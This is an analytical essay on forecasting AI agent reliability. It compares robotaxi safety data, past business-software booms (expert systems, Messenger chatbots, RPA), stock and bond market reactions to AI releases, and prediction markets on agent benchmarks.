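The critics had mocked the cars for mishandling construction, traffic cones and left turns across traffic. They were right about these failures, but the failures were a poor guide to which problems would last. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a later study of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Construction zones still cause serious trouble in 2026.

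Waymo's valuation did not follow its safety record closely either. Some analysts valued the company at more than $100 billion in early 2020. About a year later, the typical estimate was around $30 billion (Liedtke, 2026, *Google raises another $16 billion for self-driving taxi unit Waymo*), although miles per takeover had more than doubled in the meantime. Different analysts may have made the two estimates, but they are little evidence that the market was responding to the test results.

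Waymo's valuation rose 2.8-fold between October 2024 and February 2026. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% in the early study and 82% in the later ones, so the cars had barely become safer relative to human drivers, as far as the studies' somewhat different methods can show. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue also rose about 2.8-fold, from $125 million at the end of 2024 to $355 million in February 2026. A forecaster who already had the ride numbers would have learned very little about safety from the new valuation.

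A reliable system can still lose money, just as the refund agent described earlier saved its owner money despite its mistakes. Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers do, yet Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the cost comes from driving without passengers, which made up nearly half of Waymo's miles in California that quarter.

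### Two companies at the same price

An investor in early 2021 would have struggled to choose between Waymo and Cruise. Both were worth about $30 billion, their takeover rates were statistically indistinguishable, and Cruise had driven more miles in California the year before. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

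Cruise's average performance gave no sign of that outcome. One severe failure, and the company's handling of it, mattered more than the tens of thousands of miles its cars averaged between takeovers. Averages can hide rare, severe failures, which is also why Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score for AI agents.

The takeover rankings predicted survival no better than the valuations did. Argo AI, which averaged more than 10,000 miles per takeover in 2020, has also shut down. Zoox averaged only about 1,600, but Amazon bought it that year for $1.2 billion, and it now carries passengers in Las Vegas. A patient owner seems to have mattered a great deal, since Alphabet and Amazon could both afford years of losses.

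Investing in the whole field worked better than trying to pick the winner. An investor who put equal amounts into Waymo and Cruise at valuations of $30 billion each would have roughly doubled their money by February 2026, ignoring dilution from new shares, even if the Cruise stake became worthless. Likewise, a high valuation for one agent startup is better evidence that someone will build a good agent than that this startup will.

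### Why freeways proved hard

Engineers had expected freeways to be easier than city streets, and in the takeover data, safety drivers did generally intervene less on highways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver.

Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct their software and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere else. Waymo issued a second recall, of 4,488 vehicles, after its cars had entered closed lanes 11 times, and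 it still had no final fix in late November, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

None of this contradicts the crash figures, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets. The "82% fewer injury crashes" figure does not cover other roads, such as freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that freeway rides had run in only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas.

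Results vary between cities too. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). In Austin it had slightly more crashes than human drivers, though the sample was small. During a long power outage in San Francisco, many Waymo cars stalled at intersections where the traffic signals had gone dark.

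California could at least ban the cars from freeways and leave the rest of the service running. Similarly, a shop can keep using the patchy agent described earlier if its staff handle the gift-card orders.

### How far the comparison carries over to software agents

Software agents should become good enough for many unattended jobs much sooner than cars did, because their mistakes are often less harmful. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have an injury crash about every 263,000 miles. At a little over four miles a ride, that is one in roughly 60,000 rides, and an acceptable robotaxi has to do at least as well. The refund agent in the earlier example broke even with one wrong payment in ten, so its tolerable error rate is about 6,000 times the robotaxi's. The tolerable rate for an agent that approves medical treatment or moves large sums would be closer to the robotaxi's.

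Developers can also improve agents faster than self-driving cars. Waymo has to build vehicles and win permission to operate in new places, while a startup can switch all its customers to a better model within days. Devin took one to two years to meet the claim that programmers would accept most of its work, compared with four or five years for robotaxis to meet the claims made about them.

Fast updates help only if the developer has found a fix that works. Waymo can update the software in its whole fleet, but it still had to take its cars off freeways twice in six months for the same kind of mistake. Cars that share software also share its errors, which is probably why three cars entered the same closure on one day. Similarly, an AI agent that misreads a new returns policy can repeat the mistake with every customer until somebody notices, whereas a human clerk's misreading affects only the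 customers that clerk serves.

Driverless cars still get some human help. Hubbard found that remote staff helped Waymo's cars about four times per hundred rides in California in the third quarter of 2026. These workers can suggest a manoeuvre, but the car keeps control. A refund agent that passes hard cases to staff works in much the same way. The cars that drove into closed lanes apparently did not detect that they needed help.

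The warning about new territory carries over almost unchanged, since Devin did much worse on simulated office work than its coding record would have suggested. Insurers often handle this problem with credibility weighting, which combines experience in the new area with the record elsewhere:

estimated error rate = Z × (rate in the new area) + (1 − Z) × (rate elsewhere), where Z = n / (n + K).

n is the number of cases seen in the new area, and K is smaller when areas tend to differ more. Suppose a refund agent is wrong on 1% of requests at its existing customers and on five of the first 50 at a new shop. If K is 100, Z is one third and the estimate is 4%. For a very different job, such as handling insurance claims, K might be 10, and the same error counts would give an estimate of 8.5%.

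Outsiders have much less data for checking agents than for checking cars. US companies must report driverless crashes to the federal government, and IIHS could compare Waymo's record with 222 billion miles of human driving. Sellers of customer service agents do not have to report wrong refunds, and few shops publish how often their own staff make them. Outsiders could therefore take years to learn whether an agent has become reliable.

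## Expert systems, chatbots and office automation software

Three booms in business software left a much smaller public record of performance than self-driving cars, whose record is long but flawed. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that were supposed to reproduce a specialist's decisions. In 2016 they built chatbots for Facebook Messenger, and around 2020 they were buying robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats fixed clicks and data entry. None of the three has a good measure of performance taken in the same way over several years, so a forecaster can compare the money that went into them only with scattered performance figures.

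| | Expert systems | Messenger chatbots | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Match a professional with a few hundred rules | Do work that people did, such as customer service | Take over routine office work |
| Money | About $1 billion in 1985 | No reliable total | One company, UiPath, valued at $35 billion |
| Best performance figure | 95% to 98% accuracy, for one system | About 30% of requests handled without a person | A consultancy's impression of how often projects fail |
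| What survived | Rules inside ordinary business software | Simple bots with buttons | A profitable company worth far less |

### How expert systems worked

An expert system had two parts, a list of rules and a program called an inference engine that applied them. A rule for refunds might read "if the item arrived more than 30 days ago and is not faulty, refuse the refund". In one common design, the engine looked for rules whose conditions were true, added their conclusions to the facts of the case, and repeated this until it reached a decision.

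People had to write the rules that expert systems followed. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how "knowledge engineers" interviewed experts, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake back through the rules that led to it. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and the field's best-known promoter, insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a very capable professional.

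The standard success story was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a specification the factory could build from. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year.

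Fixed rules normally give the same answer to the same order every time, so XCON's pass^5 would have been about the same as its accuracy. Some forty years ago, its reported accuracy reached the 95% that the refund forecast requires, though on a much narrower job. The figure comes without an independent test or a definition of a correct order. Very consistent software is not new, but expert systems could not cope with cases their developers had not foreseen.

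Other claims from the period are harder to believe. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst recalls a United Airlines employee telling a small conference in 1984 that a flight pricing system was worth over $100 million a year to the airline. The analyst assumed the employee had misspoken, but others in the room took the claim seriously. Teknowledge, one of the leading startups, usually demonstrated a program that used about 40 rules to choose wines.

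### The cost of keeping XCON accurate

XCON began with 480 rules. Within seven years it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve per working day. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems.

DEC could probably afford this. If each of those people cost $150,000 a year, which is a high guess, the total was under $9 million, far below the savings DEC claimed. But the number of rules depends mainly on how many products a company sells and how often they change, and very little on how many orders it receives. A company with a similar range of products and a tenth of the orders might have saved $4 million and still had costs of about $9 million.

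This fits the explanation in *Communications of the ACM* that the market failed because most companies struggled to build the skills they needed. They had bought software to automate expertise but had to hire new experts to maintain it. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, attributes more of the failure to the systems themselves, which were unreliable at the edge of their knowledge and could not learn. They also tended to automate a small part of a job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that diagnoses well saves the doctor little time.

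Phillips (1999) mostly blames the companies in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, based on interviews with more than twenty people involved with the industry. The founders often came from universities and had little business experience. Their products required expertise that customers lacked and did not fit customers' existing systems. These explanations are compatible, and only Senator's is mainly about reliability.

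Today's agents do not need a person to write thousands of rules, but they still need upkeep. If a shop changes its returns policy or a supplier replaces the underlying model, an earlier accuracy score may no longer apply. Launch announcements rarely mention what it costs to keep an agent at its advertised accuracy for a year, so buyers should ask.

### A crash that was not about accuracy

Senator cites estimates that companies and investors put about $1 billion into expert systems in 1985, and a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024. Prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the 2024 figure is more than eighty times as large after adjusting for inflation, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

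Some of the 1980s money went into specialised computers for running Lisp, the programming language used in most AI research at the time. Wikipedia's timeline dates the collapse of that market to 1987. Makers such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. had lost out to general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, which cost far less and had many more customers. The crash was misleading evidence about expert systems themselves. XCON did not become less accurate that year, and DEC was still paying dozens of people to maintain it two years later.

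The main software companies declined slowly. A British firm bought Carnegie Group in 1998, another buyer acquired Inference Corporation in 1999, Teknowledge closed sometime between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Rule-based processing survived as a feature of Oracle's databases and other ordinary business software.

Oracle came out of a boom in relational databases that few people remember as a boom. Relational databases, which store records in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. Like expert systems, they began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, and startups with close ties to universities sold them. Those startups thrived. An investor in the early 1980s could not have told the two technologies apart by the excitement around them.

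Some insiders had doubts while investors were still funding the field. At its main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale University warned that excessive expectations could end in "disaster" and described a collapse much like the one that followed.

### The chatbots of 2016

Facebook opened Messenger to outside companies' bots in April 2016. Its stated promise was fairly modest. The bots would provide weather updates, receipts, shipping notifications and live automated messages, according to Naked Security's *Facebook or Google* (2017). The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, implied a more ambitious promise at the launch, that AI would do work a person would otherwise do. Facebook also offered developers a "bot engine" from Wit.ai, a startup it had bought in January 2015, according to Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger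 Looks to Shed Bot Baggage*.

Ten months later, journalists were reporting that the bots had a "70% failure rate". The figure came from one article in The Information, a technology news site, which reported that the bots could fulfil only about 30% of requests without a person stepping in. Dice's *Bots* and MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* both cite that article, while Naked Security credited the figure to The Register. Dice adds that the bots were being tested at the time, and MediaPost that Facebook did not respond to its questions in time. A reader who saw several of these articles could easily have counted one report three or four times.

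The 30% is also hard to interpret. A bot that passes a difficult request to a person may be doing what its owner wants, and a bot that completes a request may complete it wrongly. The figure is an aggregate too. Suppose that weather bots received a quarter of all requests and handled 90% of them, while shopping bots received the rest and handled 10%. The overall rate would be

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%,

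and it would describe neither kind of bot.

Customers' decisions are consistent with the 30% figure, at least for shopping. Everlane, a clothing retailer and one of the first Messenger partners, dropped its bot and went back to email, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*. Facebook later shut down M, its own assistant in Messenger, according to PhoneArena's *Facebook out of the smart assistant game for now*, but it kept two large AI departments. Without a success rate for M, its closure is weak evidence of how well it worked.

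Simpler bots lasted longer. Dice reports that Messenger began looking for ways to put buttons into conversations, for example when friends seemed to be planning a restaurant booking. Syd Lawrence, who ran a company that made bots, told The Register that they could be "really useful and powerful" but were not AI. Lawrence had a commercial interest in promoting bots, but sending receipts and shipping notices never required much intelligence.

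The ambitious promise took almost eight years to come close to being met. In February 2024 Klarna reported that its assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats. That figure and the 30% from 2017 don't establish a trend that can be extended, because the 2017 figure covers many companies' bots in testing and Klarna's covers one company's chats in live use. The improvement is probably real. It came from large language models, which the bot makers of 2016 did not have, so a forecaster at the time would eventually have been right to bet on the idea but mostly wrong to bet on those products.

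### UiPath and robotic process automation

An RPA script might copy the number from each invoice into an accounting system, as a clerk would. By the definitions used for agents, such a script is extremely consistent and not at all robust. It repeats the same steps every time, but when a button on the screen moves, it stops working or types into the wrong box.

Investors valued UiPath, the best-known RPA company, at $35 billion in February 2021. That was 60 times its recurring revenue of about $580 million, slightly more than the multiple for Cognition in December 2026. UiPath's shares began trading in April 2021.

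The business has done well since. *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs 'exactness, governance, and trust'* (Dina, 2026) reports recurring revenue of $1.998 billion at the end of October 2026, up 12% in a year. Operating income for the quarter was $80 million, up from $13 million a year earlier (UiPath, 2025). Existing customers were spending 8% more than the year before, although that figure can rise even when some customers leave.

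UiPath's shares fell sharply in September even though its revenue beat forecasts, according to Wheatley (2026), in *UiPath beats on revenue but its stock tanks after-hours*. In December they lost another 11.2% in after-hours trading because the outlook disappointed investors. *Erwartungen übertroffen* (2026), a German market report, puts the price at 13 times earnings. In September the company expected adjusted operating income of about $445 million for the year, according to secwatch.observer's *UiPath Q2 FY27* (2026). Applying the multiple to that figure would value the company at a little under $6 billion. This estimate is rough, since it ignores tax and interest and the German report may use a different year's earnings, but an error of a billion or two would not matter here.

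| | February 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of UiPath | $35 billion | roughly $6 billion |
| Recurring revenue | about $0.58 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Value divided by revenue | 60 | about 3 |

UiPath's revenue more than tripled while the company lost over 80% of its value. At today's ratio of value to recurring revenue, it would need nearly $12 billion of recurring revenue to be worth the $35 billion at which investors valued it in 2021. Those investors were right that companies would buy the software, but they paid far too much for the shares. Neither the 2021 valuation nor the later fall in the share price measured how reliable RPA scripts were.

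UiPath's revenue was also poor evidence about AI agents, at least until recently, because most of it came from scripted automation rather than agents. In late 2025 the company called itself "a global leader in agentic automation", but Quartr's *UiPath (PATH) Q3 2026 earnings summary* shows that it expected agents to make no material contribution to revenue in the fiscal year ending January 2026.

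The usual claim that 30% to 50% of RPA projects fail goes back to the consultancy EY, which wrote in 2016 that it had seen as many as 30% to 50% of initial projects fail. EY based this figure on its experience with clients' early attempts, and it sold advice on how to avoid failure. Without a count of projects or a definition of failure, nobody can estimate the figure's margin of error or tell whether the rate has changed since.

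Claims about failure rates often become broader as people repeat them. Even Senator, in an otherwise careful paper, repeats the broader version of the MIT NANDA result, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are "failing".

### Does the hype cycle exist?

Many people would fit all three stories to the hype cycle, a curve Gartner has published since 1995. A new technology passes through a trigger, a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a "slope of enlightenment" and a "plateau of productivity". If most technologies followed this curve, a crash in agent funding would be almost reassuring, because recovery would come next.

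According to Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrency, Gartner's Jackie Fenn adapted the curve from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful, but he had not measured this. He wanted to help readers distinguish the technologies that would fail from those that might not, and did not assume that they would all recover.

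In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the model's pattern in Gartner's technology databases and found "incongruences" with Gartner's reports. They still think peaks, disappointments and recoveries are worth identifying, but within other models of how technologies develop.

In Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's emerging technology charts for every year from 2000 to 2016. He concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle, in a passage quoted by Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. Some entries are on one year's chart and gone from the next. Others first appear late in the cycle, such as the smartphone, which entered in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment without having been charted at the peak or in the trough.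 Most of the important technologies of the period were missing from the early stages of the charts, according to Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle*.

The Economist's *Free exchange* extended Mullany's work in 2024 and put numbers on it. Perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread use, and six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come back. Together these figures imply roughly how many fall in at all. If four in ten recover, and those that recover make up 20% of the total, then

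share that falls into the trough = 20% / 40% = 50%.

So out of 100 technologies, about 50 have a crash, of which 20 recover and 30 do not. The other 50 never go through a trough, and many of those spread. On these estimates, if enthusiasm for agents crashed, a forecaster who knew nothing else about them would put their chance of eventual success below half.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites contrary evidence from a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which followed the general shape of the cycle before reaching wide acceptance. The results may differ because the analyses include different technologies and use different standards for matching the curve. For instance, a sample of only technologies that reached wide acceptance would contain no permanent failures. Mullany's and The Economist's results are more useful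 to a forecaster because they include technologies that disappeared.

Gartner now acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way", and says that innovations commonly take three to five years to pass through the cycle. Speech recognition looked nearly mature on the first chart, in 1995, but took decades more to get there.

Senator proposes a looser scheme in which a boom ends in disillusionment, a slow deflation to realistic expectations, or an "explosion", where the technology meets or exceeds the hopes for it. Expert systems are the example of disillusionment, and the internet is the example of an explosion. Almost any outcome would fit this scheme, so it is a sensible way to describe booms afterwards but does not help predict which outcome agents will have.

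### Why four booms don't give a base rate

A forecaster might estimate a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way, by asking how many of four booms (expert systems, chatbots, RPA and self-driving cars) met their boldest promise within three years of peak excitement. Expert systems and chatbots did not, and robotaxis missed the deadline by taking four or five years. RPA could be counted either way, because its scripts copy data as promised but did not take over routine office work in general. Including relational databases would add a fifth case and another success. The formula used for Devin's 20 tasks gives these ranges.

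| Cases counted | Successes | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four booms, with RPA as a failure | 0 of 4 | 0% to 49% |
| Four booms, with RPA as a success | 1 of 4 | 5% to 70% |
| The same four and relational databases | 2 of 5 | 12% to 77% |

One judgment call and one extra case move the estimate from zero to 40%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes a random sample and people remember some booms more than others. Phillips chose the AI companies of the 1980s because so many had failed, and reports an industry joke that once a program worked, nobody called it artificial intelligence any more. Stories about hype stopped including relational databases because they succeeded. Other booms are left out because they faded quietly. For example, *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) calls an earlier enthusiasm for software agents a possible "forgotten wave"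 of AI, and few lists of past bubbles include it.

The cases support some rough conclusions. Excitement and investment did not predict when the boldest promises would be met, since the wait ranged from four years to much longer. A narrow version of each product usually worked long before the broad one, as with XCON's orders, shipping notices and invoice scripts, so a forecast about a single well-defined job deserves a higher probability than one about a whole occupation. Prices fell for reasons largely unrelated to the software's performance. If the valuations of agent startups halved next year, a forecaster should look for a cheaper competitor or a shortage of money before concluding that the agents had got worse.

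AI agents also differ from all three kinds of software in how well their progress is documented. METR and Princeton publish something close to a record of how the best agents scored on the same tasks in each of the past three years, which nobody could look up for the software of 1985 or 2016. A forecaster should start from those results and use the old booms mainly as a reason to allow for a longer wait.

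## What share prices and bond yields add

A startup's valuation can stay the same for months, but the share price of a listed company changes every trading day. Far more people trade its shares, and sceptics can bet against the company by short selling: they borrow shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back for less. Someone who doubts a private agent startup can usually only decline to invest, which leaves optimists to set its valuation. Share prices are therefore a better summary of what investors as a whole believe, but it is hard to work out what those beliefs are about.

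### What goes into a share price

A simple formula for the value of a company is

V = D / (r − g),

where D is the cash it will pay shareholders next year, g is the rate at which that cash will grow, and r is the yearly return investors require. The required return consists of the interest rate on safe loans plus something extra for risk. The table applies the formula to an invented software company.

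| | Cash next year | Required return | Growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | 9% | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| Agents take some of its future customers | $100 million | 9% | 4% | $2.0 billion |
| Interest rates rise by one point | $100 million | 10% | 5% | $2.0 billion |
| Agents cut its costs | $125 million | 9% | 5% | $3.1 billion |

An outsider who sees a software company's shares fall by 20% can't tell whether agents or interest rates caused the fall. Better agents can also move the price in either direction. Many software companies charge for each employee who uses the product, so if agents let five claims handlers do the work of ten, an insurer needs only half as many licences. That could hurt the software company even if the five remaining handlers check everything the agents do.

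Shares of companies that gain from AI seem to respond to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of leading models and found that companies with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure in the days around the releases.

### How an event study works

That result comes from an event study, the standard way to estimate how much an announcement moved a price. It has five steps.

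1. Choose the announcement, and find out when traders could first have known about it.
2. Use earlier months to estimate how the shares normally move with the whole market.
3. Subtract the normal return from the actual one: abnormal return = R − (a + b × M), where R is the return on the shares, M is the market's return, and a and b come from the earlier months.
4. Compare the result with the size of the shares' ordinary unexplained movements.
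5. Look for other news that could have had the same effect.

Suppose, with invented figures, that software shares fall 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, that a is zero, and that software shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. The abnormal return is −4% + 1.2% = −2.8%. If unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.4%, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large on about one day in 44, or five or six times a year. A journalist who starts from a bad day and looks for a cause will therefore have several chances a year to blame a product launch that had nothing to do with the fall.

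Longer windows capture slow reactions but also more noise, which grows with the square root of the number of days. Over 25 trading days, the fall would have to be 14%, five times as large as over one day, to stand out as clearly.

A study is also certain to find a reaction on a date that was chosen because prices moved that day. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* includes among its 29 events the day in January 2025 when US markets reacted to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, a week after its release.

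### The software sell-off of early 2026

In early February 2026, shares in software companies fell sharply around the world. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) linked the fall to new plugins for Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work. Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026) reported that the plugins could automate legal, sales and marketing tasks.

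The size of the fall in software share prices depends on the start date used. The figures below come from Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026), Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) and StockCharts' *The Claude Crash*. IGV is a fund that holds American software shares.

| Window | What fell | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 February | S&P 500 software and services index | about 4.7% |
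| Six trading days to 3 February | IGV | over 14% |
| September 2025 peak to early February | IGV | 28% |

IGV fell from about $118 to $85 over the longest window. The 14% fall over six days ended at $85, so it must have started at about $99, and more than half of the total loss came before it. At least four of those six days were in January, when IGV lost 15%, its worst month since 2008. The six-day and January falls overlap, so adding them would overstate the loss.

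Even the date of the announcement is unclear. WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026) says that paying subscribers had been able to use a preview of Cowork since mid-January. An event study of the original preview would have to cover most of January's losses, while a study of the plugins might cover only a few days. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) uses event studies of announcements about agents' abilities and calls this work "intentionally exploratory", which seems right when the news overlaps this much.

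The best evidence that the plugins mattered is the order in which shares fell. Axios reports that the selling began with companies in legal software and data, such as Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom, and then spread. If investors had been reacting to a general worry about interest rates, those companies' shares would not have fallen first. Subtracting the market's return could understate the effect, because the fall in software shares lowered the whole market on 3 February. So the plugins probably caused part of that week's fall, but they can't explain the losses of the previous autumn.

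*Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that shares fell again between 20 and 24 February, then recovered somewhat when Anthropic formed partnerships with some of the same companies. The larger recovery began in April. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* that a software fund had risen 41% from its April level by mid-October. A week earlier, Jose (2026) attributed software stocks' new highs to a sharp rise in expected earnings in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*. By late November, software shares had performed about as well as chipmakers' shares since the start of the year, according to Herbert (2026) in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic.

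The February fall is weak evidence that agents had become dependable, because by the same reasoning the recovery would mean they had become less so. Yet over that period, the length of task that the best agents could finish grew from about 12 hours to about a work week. Investors seem to have changed their minds about who would profit from agents, which is a different question from how well agents work.

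### What testers had measured that week

Almost no new evidence about reliability appeared in the week of the sell-off. METR added time horizons for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 3 February and for GPT-5.2 the next day, but all three models had been on sale since November or December. GPT-5.2 had the longest 50% horizon, at about six and a half hours, compared with a little over five for the previous leader. Its 80% horizon was still under an hour. METR's tests are mainly of software tasks, so they would provide little evidence about a plugin for legal work.

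METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so traders who reacted to the plugins within days could not have had results from that kind of test. They might have tried the product themselves, but a few successful attempts, like a launch video, would show only what it could do.

METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, around the start of the second fall. An event study could not easily separate the effect of that result from that of more news about Cowork. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time but only four reliably. An investor worried about competition could reasonably have sold software shares because of the 14, but a shop deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about the four.

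### Interest rates and transformative AI

Some economists look for beliefs about AI in the bond market instead, because government bonds don't depend on any one company's profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Transformative AI here means AI that would greatly change living standards or threaten human survival.

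A simple version of their argument uses the formula

r = ρ + p + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, p is zero and g is 2%, so that r is 3%. If AI raises expected growth to 10%, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and r rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but people see an 8% yearly chance of extinction, they also have less reason to save, and r again rises to 11%.

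In their original essay, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Other economists dispute the link between expected growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, someone who expects remarkable new medicines to go on sale in ten years may want to save more to buy them. The predicted effect also depends heavily on who owns the AI. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households' wealth when the AI is invented determines how much automated labour they control, and interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In a model summarised in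 Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US government bond yields, the yearly returns investors get at current prices, changed around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It measures the change in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it.

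Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a bond with a single payment in ten years' time by about 1%. Andrews and Farboodi had also found falls in an earlier version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, so the pattern held when they added many later releases.

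To test whether chance could explain the result, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each year as the real release dates. They also ran a check that kept the release dates but shifted the bond data in time. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

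| Trading days before and after release | Random dates | Shifted bond data |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |

Allowing for the two windows doubles the lowest figure to 7.8%, which is fair evidence of an effect but far from conclusive. The windows of different releases also overlap. There were 16 releases in 2025, each with a window of 61 trading days, so an average trading day that year fell in about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the releases' effects, but this works fully only if every release has the same effect.

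They also divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved earlier, which makes a connection with AI more plausible.

The direction of the effect is hard to explain. In the simple formula, lower yields mean lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would correspond to a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth. But yields could also fall while growth speeds up if AI profits go to wealthy people who save a lot, or if they improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose after releases of models that anyone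 can download and fell after releases of closed ones, so the total effect of AI news may be smaller than either effect alone.

Bond yields are far too broad a measure for forecasting how reliably an AI agent will handle refunds. AI could raise growth by speeding up medical research, even if scientists checked every result. An agent could also become perfect at refunds without visibly affecting the world economy. Even knowing for certain what bond investors expect would reveal almost nothing about any particular agent's error rate.

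### Contracts on a measured result

A price would be far more useful if it came from a contract tied to a specific reliability result. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the refund forecast comes true by the end of 2027 and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 30 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 20 cents by buying, while one who thinks it is 10% expects to gain by selling. Ignoring fees and interest, the price is roughly the market's estimate of the probability.

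Most real-money prediction markets on AI concern questions other than the reliability of agents. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) counted dozens of them, with $25 million in total trading on which company would have the top model on a given date. Some use Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer, so those markets measure popularity more than reliability.

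Traders put much less money into contracts that relate more closely to agents' performance. Orrery's *Will the next Claude Opus model debut with a Humanity's Last Exam* tracks a contract on whether a new model will score at least 50% on a difficult exam. In July 2026 the contract traded at 47 cents, with $1,700 traded in a day and $1,300 available to trade against. The exam tests a model's knowledge, though, rather than whether it can do a job successfully time after time.

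Some contracts on METR's results trade on Manifold, a site that uses a play currency called mana. They include *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* and *Ratio of Claude Mythos METR 50% to 80% time horizon*.

| Contract | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% horizon for models released by the end of February 2026 | 91 | 89,000 |
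| An 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026 | 70 | 19,000 |
| Claude Mythos's 50% horizon divided by its 80% horizon | 4 | 586 |

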